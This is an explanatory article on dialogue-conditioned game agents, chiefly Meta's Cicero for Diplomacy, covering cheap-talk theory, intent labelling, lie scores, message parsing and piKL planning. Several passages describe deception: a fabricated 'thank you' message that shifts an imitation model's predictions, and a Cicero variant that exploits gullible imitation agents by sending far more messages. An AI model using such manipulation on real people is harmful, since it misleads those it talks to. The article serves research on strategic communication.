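# Dialogue-conditioned game agents: how AI players connect negotiation with their moves

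## Why messages matter in games where players also move

A dialogue-conditioned game agent is a program that plays games in which the players talk as well as move. It uses the other players' messages to choose its moves, and sends messages that support those moves. The best-documented example is Cicero, which a team at Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

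Such an agent must decide what to say and what to do on every turn, and each decision depends on the other. If France promises to stay out of the English Channel, England's best move changes, because England can now leave the south coast unguarded. That changes what France gains by breaking the promise. By contrast, a chess program only has to choose its moves. Bakhtin and colleagues note that communication has no value in purely adversarial games such as chess, Go and poker.

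### Cheap talk in two small games

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that do not directly change anyone's payoff, bind nobody and cannot be verified by the listener. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, point out that such messages can still change payoffs a great deal, because people act on what they hear. Whether they should act on it depends on the game.

In matching pennies, two players, a speaker and a listener, each lay down a coin. The listener wins a point from the speaker if the coins match and loses a point to the speaker if they differ. Before they play, the speaker announces "heads". Let *p* be the chance that the speaker plays heads after that announcement. A listener who knows *p* can play the more likely side and win an average of |2*p* − 1| points from the speaker. The speaker can avoid that loss by tossing the coin fairly. So in equilibrium, where neither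 player can gain by changing strategy alone, *p* is one half after every announcement, and the message carries no information.

Real opponents are sometimes more gullible than that. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allied feint at Calais before the Normandy landings and allows for players of limited rationality. In some cases in the model, rational players exploit the others by lying and are never fooled themselves. A chess program does not need to bluff, though it could perhaps fool a credulous opponent in the same way.

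In the second game, the players can gain together. Each chooses to cooperate or defect, and the table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Defect** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both players do best if both cooperate, but cooperating is risky. A player who thinks the other will cooperate with probability *q* expects 9*q* from cooperating and 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*) from defecting, so cooperating is worthwhile only if *q* is at least 7/8. One player might promise to cooperate to reassure the other. If the listener believes the promise and cooperates, the speaker earns 9 by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. Farrell and Rabin call such a message self-committing. But a speaker who means to defect would make the same promise, since a trusting partner raises the defector's payoff from 7 to 8. The promise is therefore not self-signalling, their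 term for a message that the speaker wants believed only when it is true. The game theorist Robert Aumann, who devised the example in 1990, concluded that the promise conveys nothing. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of this argument but suspected that talk would still help a good deal.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the point on 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them students, who played for money with changing partners. In some sessions, one player in each pair first marked an intended move on a slip of paper for the other to read. With the payoffs above, multiplied by ten and paid in pesetas, both players cooperated in 86 per cent of pairings (77 of 90), compared with 17 per cent without slips. People evidently, and correctly, took the promise as information.

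The order of decisions also mattered. In a variant that paid a lone cooperator 10 pesetas instead of nothing, joint cooperation reached 88 per cent when senders wrote the message before choosing a move. It fell to 38 per cent when everyone knew that senders had chosen the move first, though the six groups differed widely, with two cooperating almost throughout and two soon stopping. A software agent may well choose its move first too. Cicero, for example, plans its moves and then writes messages to fit them, although it replans whenever it sends or receives a message.

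Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), however, supported Aumann's view in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, finding that agreements are fragile when each player strictly prefers that the other cooperate. By Charness's account of their data, players who could both send messages announced cooperation 81 per cent of the time but cooperated only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without messages. Charness reran their payoffs with one-way messages and got 84 per cent joint cooperation, so the payoffs alone do not explain the gap. Messages did not secure cooperation when Charness tested a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting pays more whatever the other player does. There, 79 per cent of senders still promised to cooperate, but only about one in ten of those kept the promise.

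### Talk about what a player knows

Players also talk about facts that only they know, such as what a third player told them or which side they are secretly on. Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, who knows her own ability, and a firm called Rayco, which must place her in a demanding or an undemanding job. If Sally wants the job that suits her, she tells Rayco the truth and Rayco can believe her. But if she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

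In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel worked out the cases in between. Suppose Sally's ability *t* is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and she would like Rayco to believe it is *t* + *b*, slightly more than the truth. Both sides' losses grow with the square of the error. Precise claims cannot work because Rayco would discount them and Sally would inflate them further to compensate, but a coarse claim can. If Sally reports only "low" or "high", depending on whether her ability is below or above *a*, Rayco assumes the middle of the reported range, either *a*/2 or (1 + *a*)/2. Sally has no reason to lie if she is indifferent between the two reports when her ability is exactly *a*. This requires *a* + *b* to fall halfway between Rayco's two estimates, so *a* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

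With *b* = 0.1, the line falls at 0.3 and the estimates are 0.15 and 0.65. If Sally's ability is 0.25, she would like Rayco to believe 0.35. Saying "high" would make his estimate 0.30 too high, while "low" would make it only 0.20 too low, so she honestly says "low". Once *b* reaches 1/4, no dividing line exists and talk conveys nothing. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under standard assumptions, the speaker in equilibrium always reveals only a range. In their model, talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, repaired errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem still holds.

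Even when the players' interests agree perfectly, there is always another equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker, knowing this, babbles. Farrell and Rabin dismiss this equilibrium as absurd for people who share a language. People start from the literal meaning of a remark and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

### Diplomacy and hidden-role games

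In Diplomacy, seven players each command one of the great powers of Europe in 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, and each lets its owner maintain one army or fleet. A player who controls 18 centres wins. The survivors can also agree to a draw, and online games may stop at a turn limit and score each player by the centres held. The game has no dice. Each turn opens with a negotiation period, in which players talk privately in pairs. Everyone then secretly writes one order for each unit, and all the orders take effect at once.

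A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also carry an army across water. All units are equally strong, so an attacker needs another unit's support to push out a defender. If Austria orders its army in Vienna into Bohemia, and Italy's army in Tyrolia supports the move, the attack outnumbers an unsupported defender two to one and succeeds. An attack on the supporting unit usually cancels its support.

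Units can support those of another player, so much of the negotiation is bargaining over support. Italy gains nothing directly by helping Austria into Bohemia, but it helps because Austria has promised something in return, perhaps a year later in game time. No rule holds Austria to that promise, and Austria can't see Italy's order before committing its own army. Once the players have taken the neutral centres, one player's gain is another's loss, so most allies have a motive to betray each other from the start. Players call Diplomacy with free negotiation "full-press" and the version without messages "no-press". Cicero sent and received an average of 292 messages per full-press game.

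In hidden-role games, the uncertainty is instead about who is on whose side. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves and know one another, while the villagers know only their own roles. The werewolves choose a victim each night, and the survivors argue and vote to expel one player each day. The villagers win by expelling every werewolf, and the werewolves win when they match the villagers in number. Avalon replaces the killings with missions that hidden traitors can sabotage. In the video game Among Us, impostors kill crew members doing chores, and the survivors hold meetings to vote someone off the ship.

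Voting is a move in these games, and much of the evidence players use to decide their votes comes from talk. Everybody says "I am a villager", so listeners learn little from it, just as they learn little from Sally's claim to high ability when she wants the demanding job regardless of her ability. They have to rely on things a liar finds harder to keep consistent, such as who accused whom and how each player then voted.

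### Why practice against copies is not enough

Most recent agents learn to play from data or experience. They usually learn a policy, which gives a probability for each possible move in a given situation, or a value function, which estimates the score a player can expect from a position or a set of moves. A program can use a value function to judge a plan without following it to the end of the game.

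One way to get a policy is behavioural cloning, which trains a model on records of human games until it predicts the moves that people made. The model plays recognisably like a human, mistakes included, and nothing in the training pushes it to play better than the people it copies. Another way is self-play, which uses no human records. The agent plays many games against copies of itself and shifts its policy towards whatever scored well.

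Self-play is enough to train an agent for a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that certain self-play algorithms converge on a policy that no opponent can beat on average in any finite game of this kind, provided the game favours neither side. In matching pennies, for example, a player who tosses a fair coin breaks even on average against any opponent, so an agent can ignore human habits.

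Cooperation removes that guarantee. In the 9-7-8-0 game, joint cooperation and joint defection are both stable, and an agent that has learned to cooperate with its own copies scores 0 against a partner that habitually defects. Language makes the problem worse, because almost any code will work. Farrell and Rabin observe that Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low and still get the right job, as long as Rayco knew the code. Copies of a single agent would know the code because they had settled on it together, but a human partner would not.

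Both failures have occurred in practice. Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier negotiating agents whose language became uninterpretable during self-play even as they kept succeeding at their task. They also report a self-play agent that was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people because its moves did not fit what potential allies expected, although those games were no-press. More computing power would not necessarily fix this, since the agent may have found a good way to play with copies of itself rather than with people. Cicero's designers therefore trained its planner with a penalty for straying too far from human behaviour.

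### Negotiating in a formal language

Programmers wrote Diplomacy-playing programs for decades before any of the programs could negotiate in ordinary English. Danny Loeb, who designed one of the languages for such programs, recounts a legend that a program played in the first postal game, in 1963, and was eliminated in the third year of play. Avalon Hill, the game's publisher, sold a computer version in 1982 with very limited playing ability.

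Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann introduced negotiation with Diplomat, an agent they developed at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in the 1980s. Their overview, *Diplomat, an Agent in a Multi Agent Environment*, contrasts it with chess programs because Diplomat had to choose intermediate goals and then explain them to potential allies or hide them. *Designing and Building a Negotiating Automated Agent* (1995) describes its five modules, named like the parts of a government: a Prime Minister, a Ministry of Defense, a Foreign Office, a Headquarters and Intelligence.

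Diplomat avoided having to understand English by negotiating in a formal language, which Kraus, Ephrati and Lehmann (1989) describe in *Evaluation of Suggestions during Automated Negotiations*. The language had four kinds of message: declarations, questions, suggestions and answers. Diplomat judged a general suggestion, such as one from England for a cooperation agreement with France against Germany, by quick rules of thumb, and kept talking if there was any hope of profit. For a detailed suggestion, it searched for a complete plan that contained every order the suggestion named, none that it ruled out, and at least one order towards each general aim. It then compared the plan's expected profit with that of other plans. Diplomat treated a detail as agreed until the other side contradicted it in word or deed, because its designers had found that human negotiators do the same.

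Kraus and colleagues report that Diplomat played better than an experienced player over 100 seasons. At two seasons to the game year, that is probably only a handful of games. They also report that Diplomat correctly predicted whether the ally intended to keep the agreement for 92 per cent of the 63 agreements they examined. They do not report how many agreements the allies kept. If the allies kept nearly all of them, a program that always predicted loyalty would have scored about as well.

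In 2002 a group of hobbyist programmers began the Diplomacy AI Development Environment, or DAIDE, so that different people's programs could play one another. DAIDE's *Diplomacy AI Development Environment Message Syntax*, which builds on Loeb's language, arranges negotiation in levels. Level 0 has no negotiation, level 10 adds peace and alliances, level 20 adds proposals for particular orders, and the ladder continues through conditional offers at level 100 to requests for explanations at level 130. Austria's request for Italian help in Bohemia looks like this:

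`PRP (XDO ((ITA AMY TYR) SUP (AUS AMY VIE) MTO BOH))`

PRP marks a proposal and XDO an order that the proposer wants carried out. The rest is the order itself, written almost as Italy would submit it to the game server. An arrangement takes effect only when every recipient has accepted it in a message to all the other parties. At level 80, a player can quote an earlier message and demand an explanation for moves that contradict it. The permitted replies include SRY ("I'm sorry").

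A fixed vocabulary did not settle every question of meaning. The syntax document defines some proposals, including peace, only vaguely, so each programmer had to decide what peace ruled out. *Coding Press*, a set of notes on a DAIDE program called Albert, counts it as a breach when the other power moves into a province that holds one of Albert's units or supply centres, or supports another unit's move there. An alliance required no activity to stay in force. Another programmer could define both differently and still consider their program faithful to its agreements. In 2009, only a small number of programs used even level 10 messages.

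The syntax also has a level 8000, far above the rest, for free text. A message at this level can be any string of characters, and the document doesn't define its meaning.

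## Turning a message into a set of intended actions

Cicero is a set of separate models that run in a loop. When a message arrives, a model trained on human games uses the board and the conversation to predict what each player is likely to do. A planner then shifts those predictions towards moves that benefit the player making them, using a value function to judge the results. It picks Cicero's own orders in response. Cicero then selects the orders that its next message should reflect, both for itself and for the recipient. A language model writes candidate messages from those orders, and a series of filters removes any that make no sense, contradict the plan or are strategically poor. Another model, the scheduler, helps decide whether to write to a given player. At the end of the turn, Cicero submits the orders from its latest plan.

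Cicero's designers connected its planner, which works with orders, to its language model, which works with English, using what they called an intent. Bakhtin and colleagues define the intent of a message as the moves that its sender and recipient are most likely to make if nobody writes anything more. It covers the current turn through the next turn in which units move. If Italy asks Austria, "Could you support me into BUL [Bulgaria] in return?", the intent contains Italy's move into Bulgaria, Austria's order to support it, and orders for all their other units.

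An intent specifies exact orders, much as a DAIDE proposal does, but the other players never see it. It lets the planner choose which moves are worth proposing. It also means the language model does not have to learn which moves are legal or sensible.

### Why the moves people played are poor labels

The language model learned to write Diplomacy messages from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 games played on webDiplomacy.net. For the model to follow intents during play, the designers had to pair every training message with the intent behind it, which the players had not recorded.

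Bakhtin and colleagues decided against labeling each message with the orders that the two players submitted at the end of the turn, because the sender may have been lying and later messages may have changed the plan. In their example, England asks whether France would like the fleet in the North Sea to support France's unit in Belgium. France says no, because that unit is moving to Holland, and England agrees to support the move instead. Both players then submit orders for the move to Holland. Labeling England's first message with those orders would teach the language model to offer support in Belgium when the plan was to attack Holland.

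Players also break agreements often enough to matter. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, used an automatic detector to find 11,008 agreements about particular units in human games from the same website. The player made the agreed move in 8,344 of them, or about three-quarters. The true share of agreements kept may be higher, because only 63 per cent of the detected agreements in a hand-checked sample were real.

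### How Cicero's designers labelled the messages

The designers first trained a model to predict a player's orders from the conversation, the board, recent orders and the player's rating. The model writes the orders as text, one for each unit. A model trained on every game would learn that players sometimes break their promises, so the designers wanted to train it only on turns in which players were honest.

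Nobody had marked the lies in these games. The designers therefore looked for turns after which somebody would be likely to complain. They drew up a set *M* of messages such as "you lied to me last turn" and used a language model to estimate how likely each player was to open the next turn with one of them. Bakhtin and colleagues define the resulting lie score as

*L* = max over *i*, *j* of Σ *P*(*i* sends *m* to *j*), summed over every *m* in *M*.

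The probabilities depend on what the players said during the turn and on the position after their moves. If England promises to support France but attacks it instead, France becomes more likely to complain and the score rises. The formula takes the maximum over all pairs of players, so one likely complaint gives the whole turn a high score. The designers dropped the 5 per cent of turns with the highest scores.

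The lie score misses lies that the victim has no reason to notice, such as an invented rumour about a third player. This matters little here because the labels contain only orders. The score may also flag a player who honestly changed plans without telling anyone, but those turns are bad training data too.

The 5 per cent cut-off may have been too low. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 842 lies among 17,289 messages from twelve other games in which players had marked their own lies. That is about 5 per cent of messages, but a turn usually contains many messages, so the share of turns containing a lie was probably higher. Some dishonest turns therefore probably stayed in Cicero's training data.

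The designers applied the trained model to each message in turn. They deleted everything after the message, so the model would predict orders as if the conversation had ended there. They then added two invented messages, one from each player, both reading "I've entered those orders." This made the model treat whatever the message proposed as agreed, even if the real recipient had refused.

The designers ran the model separately for the two players. To predict the sender's orders, they gave it all of the sender's conversations up to that point. To predict the recipient's, they gave it only the conversation between the two, so that it would treat the recipient as coordinating with the sender alone. The predicted orders became the intent. For England's opening question, the intent is that the North Sea fleet supports the French unit in Belgium, which holds. For England's later message agreeing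 to help, the intent changes to the attack on Holland.

To check the labels, the designers read 194 messages and wrote down the orders each one referred to. For example, "Can you move Munich to Burgundy?" refers to the order moving the army in Munich to Burgundy. They then counted how often the model's prediction included those orders as they added improvements one at a time.

| Labelling model | Predictions that include the hand-labelled orders |
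|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 77% |
| Started from a model already trained on Diplomacy messages | 87% |
| With the invented agreement added | 93% |
| With the least truthful turns removed | 97% |

The invented agreement is a simple trick that improved the predictions considerably. Removing the suspected lies accounts for the last four points, or about eight messages on this small test. The test is also lenient, because a prediction passes if it includes the right order, regardless of what it predicts for the other units.

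A second check, on far more messages, measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a language model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On human messages held back from training, adding intents lowered the perplexity of Cicero's language model from 7.94 to 7.70. Adding the board and the order history had lowered it only from 8.02 to 7.94. The intent labels therefore carry information about what people write that the model could not easily get from the position.

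Even a correct intent includes many actions that its message doesn't discuss. Bakhtin and colleagues give an illustrative training example in which Turkey asks Austria to support its fleet into the Ionian Sea. The intent lists five Austrian orders and four Turkish ones for that turn, followed by plans for the winter and the next spring. Only two of the nine current orders concern the request, and they aren't marked, so the language model has to infer from the conversation what Turkey would want to talk about.

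### Parsing a message into a graph

A different approach records what a message states, without predicting what anyone will do. Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013) set out a general scheme for this, Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*. AMR turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom. The main event is at the top, and labelled arrows lead from it to the participants and any further events.

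Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, adapted AMR to Diplomacy to measure how often Cicero and human players persuaded one another or broke their word. Their annotators worked through 8,878 utterances from human games, each between one word and several sentences long. The annotators could see each message's sender and recipient, the season and, where available, a map of the units.

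The annotators left the graph empty for 4,412 utterances, about half, because these contained no game move (for example, "Lemme think about your idea"). Of the rest, only 598 gave all the information needed. Another 3,306 left out something such as the type of unit, its location or its country, and 562 expressed agreement without stating what the player was agreeing to. Players can leave these things out because both are looking at the same map.

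DAIDE would reject most such messages because the sender must fill in every part of an order, while AMR allows gaps. Wongkamjan and colleagues also added concepts that DAIDE lacks, including betraying, threatening, warning and fearing, and labels for an action's purpose and conditions.

The researchers then trained a parser to produce the graphs automatically. They scored it with SMATCH, which measures how closely the parser's graph matches the human annotator's on a scale from 0 to 100. A parser trained only on general English scored 22.8. Training it on the Diplomacy annotations raised the score to 61.9, and including each message's sender and recipient in the input raised it to 64.6. Marking those two names with special codes raised it to 65.4, and replacing pronouns with country names and some abbreviated provinces with their full names raised it to 66.6.

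Most of the improvement came from the Diplomacy annotations. Some of it probably came from learning which sentences to ignore, since a general parser tries to represent every sentence and the annotators had left half of theirs blank. The final parser still made many errors. In one game, Italy promised to retreat from Serbia to Budapest if another player forced its unit out, but the parser recorded a promise to move to Serbia. The parser also sometimes interpreted short replies such as "Sure" as agreement to an impossible move.

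A SMATCH score of 66.6 is not directly comparable with Cicero's 97 per cent. SMATCH compares whole graphs, including graphs for vague messages, while Cicero's designers checked only whether certain orders appeared in a longer list.

### One message through both methods

In an example from Wongkamjan and colleagues, England tells Germany that it can steal St Petersburg from Russia if it is in Sweden next turn. England adds, "I will support you there." England has a fleet in Norway, and Germany has one in the Skagerrak, the sea west of Sweden.

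An AMR annotator represents the first sentence as a possibility, in which Germany gains St Petersburg from Russia, with a condition attached, that Germany is in Sweden. The second sentence is harder. "There" could mean Sweden or St Petersburg, and England's fleet in Norway could reach either. The annotators took it to mean Sweden and used the map to fill in the units. With plain labels in place of AMR's codes, their reading looks roughly like this:

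```
support
    supporter: England's fleet in Norway
    supported action: move
        unit: Germany's fleet in the Skagerrak
        destination: Sweden
```

The message mentions neither fleet. A parser that receives only the text and the names of the two countries would have to leave the fleets out, and another program would need to find them on the map.

Cicero's labelling model would take the position on the map and the conversation up to England's message, add the two invented confirmations, and predict a full set of orders. If its prediction matched the annotators' interpretation of the message, Germany's orders would include moving the Skagerrak fleet to Sweden, and England's would include supporting that move from Norway. The predicted orders are for particular units, so nobody would have to work out separately which fleets England meant.

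However, the intent would not show St Petersburg as a destination, even though reaching it is England's whole argument for the plan. Sweden does not border St Petersburg on the Diplomacy map, so a fleet that has just reached Sweden needs two more moves to get there, and Cicero's intents include only one more. The intent would probably show the fleet setting off in the right direction, but it would not record that one move depended on the other.

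### What each method leaves out

The two methods differ most clearly on vague promises. If England writes "I'll help you against Russia", Cicero's labelling model has to produce exact orders, so it assigns England a precise promise that England never made. The AMR graph leaves the details blank, which is more faithful to the message, but a program can't easily check an incomplete graph against England's moves at the end of the turn.

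An intent can omit a threat. Suppose England threatens to attack Brest if France enters the English Channel. If the threat works, France stays out and England doesn't attack, so the most likely orders include neither move. The invented reply "I've entered those orders" also makes little sense after a threat. The Diplomacy version of AMR can record both the threat and its condition.

Questions are a problem for both methods. The University of Colorado's *Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR)* page lists questions among the things that general AMR covers, but the Diplomacy annotators kept only what seemed useful for the game. Cicero asks questions because its language model imitates people, who ask them. In one published example, Cicero as England asks France, "What's the plan for Bel?" But an intent contains only orders, so the planner cannot direct the language model to seek information.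 Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say it also applies to explaining a move or choosing when to reveal information.

They also acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over the course of a game. An offer to work together against Austria for the next three years produces an intent covering only this turn and the next few months of game time. AMR has a concept for alliances, but the check that Wongkamjan and colleagues built on their parser covers only moves, so it missed a case in which a human playing Italy deceitfully accepted an alliance with Cicero, which was playing Turkey.

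Many lies are about things other than moves. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues sorted the 842 lies by keyword and classed only 286 as lies about moves. The others included false excuses, pretended loyalty and a large group left unsorted. The researchers also built a lie detector that relies on parsed proposals. It missed 61 lies in a test, and 41 of those contained no proposal that the parser could represent.

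Intents also leave out tone, so a polite request for support and a rude one can be represented by the same orders. Bakhtin and colleagues considered adding tone, the moves of third parties, and a way to focus a message on particular orders. They decided against it because richer intents are harder to label and harder for the planner to choose, and because unusual combinations might give the language model inputs unlike its training data.

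There is some evidence that this put them at a disadvantage. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label messages from human games with eight tactics, then compared each tactic with the supply centres the player gained that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, followed by building rapport at 0.20. Apologies, reasoning and sharing information were each at about 0.18, and compliments and reassurance were at about 0.15.

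These correlations are weak, and they don't show that friendliness wins centres. A player whose game is going well may have more allies to be friendly with. But the correlations fit the view that moves are the most useful single thing to represent and that much of negotiation is about other things. The study also supports the worry about labelling. Three experts who labelled the same 128 messages reached an agreement score of 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and earlier crowd workers had done worse.

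The two methods can also work together. Cicero's model predicts an order for every unit, including units nobody mentioned, so an intent on its own does not show whether anybody agreed to anything. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore ran the model with and without the turn's conversation and looked for units whose predicted orders differed. They also had GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, list the places the players had mentioned, and ignored changes unrelated to those places.

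They tested this on five hand-labelled games, holding back a fifth of the data. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported agreements that are real with the share of real agreements found, and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4o alone scored 0.34, a classifier using only the changes in predicted orders scored 0.44, and the combination scored 0.55. Nearly all the gain came from fewer false alarms. All three methods still missed more than half of the agreements, although the held-back data probably contained fewer than a hundred. Newer language models may well do better than GPT-4o.

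A program that uses a general language model for the whole game does not have to translate messages into orders during negotiation. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) instructs the model to summarise its negotiations in ordinary sentences, including which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to make them.

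## Predicting other players from what they say, and choosing a move

When England offers to leave the English Channel, Cicero has to estimate how likely England is to do so before planning its own move. It starts with predictions from its imitation model, which was trained on human games. The offer raises this model's estimate of the chance that England will leave.

A simpler agent could stop there. It would trust these predictions and submit whatever orders the model rated most likely for its own side.

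### Why imitation is not enough

An agent that relied on an imitation model to predict moves from dialogue would be easy to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes a position in which the imitation model gave a 94 per cent chance that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia wanted the army to go to Belgium instead, and sent England a message thanking it for agreeing to this. England had not agreed, but after the message the model gave an 85 per cent chance that the army would go to Belgium.

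In human games, players rarely send thanks like this unless there was an agreement. The agreement causes both the thanks and the move, so the thanks predict the move well. The model learned that link from the records, but the link fails when someone sends the thanks to bring about the move. Meta's *CICERO* (2022), a plain-language account of the project, gives a similar example in which a player says they are glad the agent agreed to leave Paris. An imitation agent might then leave Paris even if that was an obvious blunder.

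The number of messages can also mislead an imitation model. Brown and colleagues ran simulated games between one agent and six copies of another. They scored each player by squaring its number of supply centres and dividing by the sum of all seven players' squares, so equally good players would average 14.3 per cent. A single Cicero averaged 32.0 per cent against six imitation agents, and 50.4 per cent when the researchers made it send about four times as many messages. It did no worse when they also removed the intents that tie its messages to its plans. The imitation agents had learned that players who exchange many friendly messages tend to treat each other well, so a talkative opponent could exploit them. Against six copies of Cicero, the extra messages raised the score only from 14.3 to 15.7 per cent, which could be chance.

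Imitation agents also tend to be weak players. One averaged 4.5 per cent against six copies of Cicero. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports the same weakness in chess. The strongest Maia chess program learned to predict the moves of players rated 1900 to 1999, but it appears to play below that level except in very fast games. Jacob and colleagues suggest that good players plan ahead, and that a model that only copies their moves does not capture this planning.

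### Weighing habit against self-interest

Jacob and colleagues' remedy was piKL, a planning method that treats each player as wanting two things. The player wants a high expected score, and it also wants to stay close to the anchor policy, which in Cicero is the imitation model's prediction. For player *i*, piKL maximises

*U*(π) = *u*(π, π₋ᵢ) − λ *D*(π ‖ τ).

Here π is the player's policy, π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies, and *u* is the player's expected score. The anchor policy is τ. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

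*D*(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)), summed over every possible move *a*.

This distance is zero when the two policies match, and grows as π puts more probability on moves that are unlikely under the anchor. The number λ sets how large the penalty for this distance is.

Suppose for the moment that the other players' policies stay fixed, and let *Q*(*a*) be the expected score from move *a*. At the best policy, the player can't gain by shifting a little probability from one move to another. This requires *Q*(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) to be the same for every move. Rearranging gives

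π(*a*) = τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of τ(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ) over all moves and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, piKL takes the human probability of each move and multiplies it by a factor that rises with the move's value. As Brown and colleagues explain, λ is the gain in expected score that multiplies the odds of the better move by *e*, or about 2.7. With a very large λ, the prediction is almost pure imitation. With a very small one, the player simply takes the most valuable move.

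In an example with invented numbers, Cicero and another player face each other across a border, and the other player has promised not to attack if Cicero withdraws. After the promise, the anchor gives "keep" a probability of 0.8 and "attack" 0.2. Keeping the promise is worth 0.10 to the other player, and attacking is worth 0.16.

With λ = 0.1, the anchor's odds of 4 to 1 are multiplied by exp(−0.06/0.1), or about 0.55, which gives odds of about 2.2 to 1. piKL therefore predicts "keep" with probability 0.69. With λ = 0.03, the multiplier is exp(−2), or about 0.14, and the probability of "keep" falls to 0.35.

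Suppose withdrawing is worth 0.20 to Cicero if the other player keeps the promise and 0.08 if it attacks. Holding the border is worth 0.15 and 0.13 in those cases, respectively.

| λ | Predicted chance of "keep" | Cicero's expected score if it withdraws | If it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.162 | 0.144 |
| 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.122 | 0.137 |

Withdrawing is better in the first case and holding in the second. The better choice changes at a probability of one half. The promise and the temptation to break it are the same in both cases, which differ only in how strongly human habit is assumed to influence the move.

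One update is not enough, because the other player's values depend on what Cicero does. Suppose Cicero switches to holding, and this cuts the value of an attack from 0.16 to 0.11. A fresh update with λ = 0.03 then predicts "keep" at 0.74, which would send Cicero back to withdrawing. To stop the predictions from swinging back and forth, piKL keeps a running average. If π^Δt is the new policy calculated in round *t*, the prediction becomes

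πᵗ = ((*t* − 1)/*t*) πᵗ⁻¹ + (1/*t*) π^Δt.

After two rounds the prediction is halfway between 0.35 and 0.74, or about 0.55. The third update counts for only a third of the average, the fourth for a quarter, and so on.

Jacob and colleagues proved that the averaged policy ends up within a KL divergence of *D*/λ from the anchor, where *D* is an upper bound on the player's possible reward. In two-player zero-sum games, the averages also approach an equilibrium of the original game, with an error that shrinks as λ does. This second guarantee doesn't cover Diplomacy, which has seven players. If the anchor gives every move the same probability, piKL reduces to an older model from economics, quantal response equilibrium, in which people make a mistake less often the more it lowers their reward.

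### How well piKL predicts people

Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on 226 human games of no-press Diplomacy held out from training. With λ = 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as accurately as the imitation model and scored 1.4 times as much as that model when playing against six imitation agents. With λ = 0.001, it scored higher and predicted people's orders better than planners that weren't anchored to the imitation model.

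In chess, a similar kind of planning raised the Maia model's accuracy in predicting players rated around 1900 from 53.2 to 54.3 per cent. But in Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy over imitation. Meta's claim that piKL models human play better than imitation alone is therefore stronger than these Diplomacy results support. The Diplomacy tests also used games without messages, so they don't measure how well piKL predicts a player who has just made a promise.

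### Allowing for different kinds of player

The result in the border example depends on λ, and Cicero can't know the right value for a stranger, who might keep their word out of habit or attack as soon as they would benefit. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Meta dealt with this problem in an earlier no-press agent, Diplodocus. Their method, distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL), draws a new λ for each player from a probability distribution in every round of the calculation. Each λ can be thought of as a type of player, and the distribution as a record of how common each type is.

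Cicero uses six equally likely values, roughly 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3. In the border example, it predicts an attack almost with certainty at the three lowest values, but gives "keep" a probability of 0.77 at the highest. The probability of "keep" averages about 0.30 over all six, so Cicero would hold. Averaging leaves both moves with substantial probability, even though the gain from attacking, 0.06, is large for a game in which the average score is 0.143.

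Cicero also adjusts the six λ values to the position. It simulates 100 continuations up to the next round of moves and measures how much each player's estimated score varies. If the variation is about twice the level typical of the start of a game, λ roughly doubles. Brown and colleagues had informally observed that people seem less sensitive to a given difference in score when a lot is uncertain. On the first turn, the designers multiplied every λ by ten so that Cicero would predict and play the variety of openings that people use.

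### Private conversations and hidden deals

Diplodocus could run its calculation for all seven players at once because their orders were the only secrets in its games. In full-press Diplomacy, the same calculation would assume players have information they don't have. If Cicero, playing Italy, talks to Austria about a move to Venice, France can't respond to that conversation because it never saw it.

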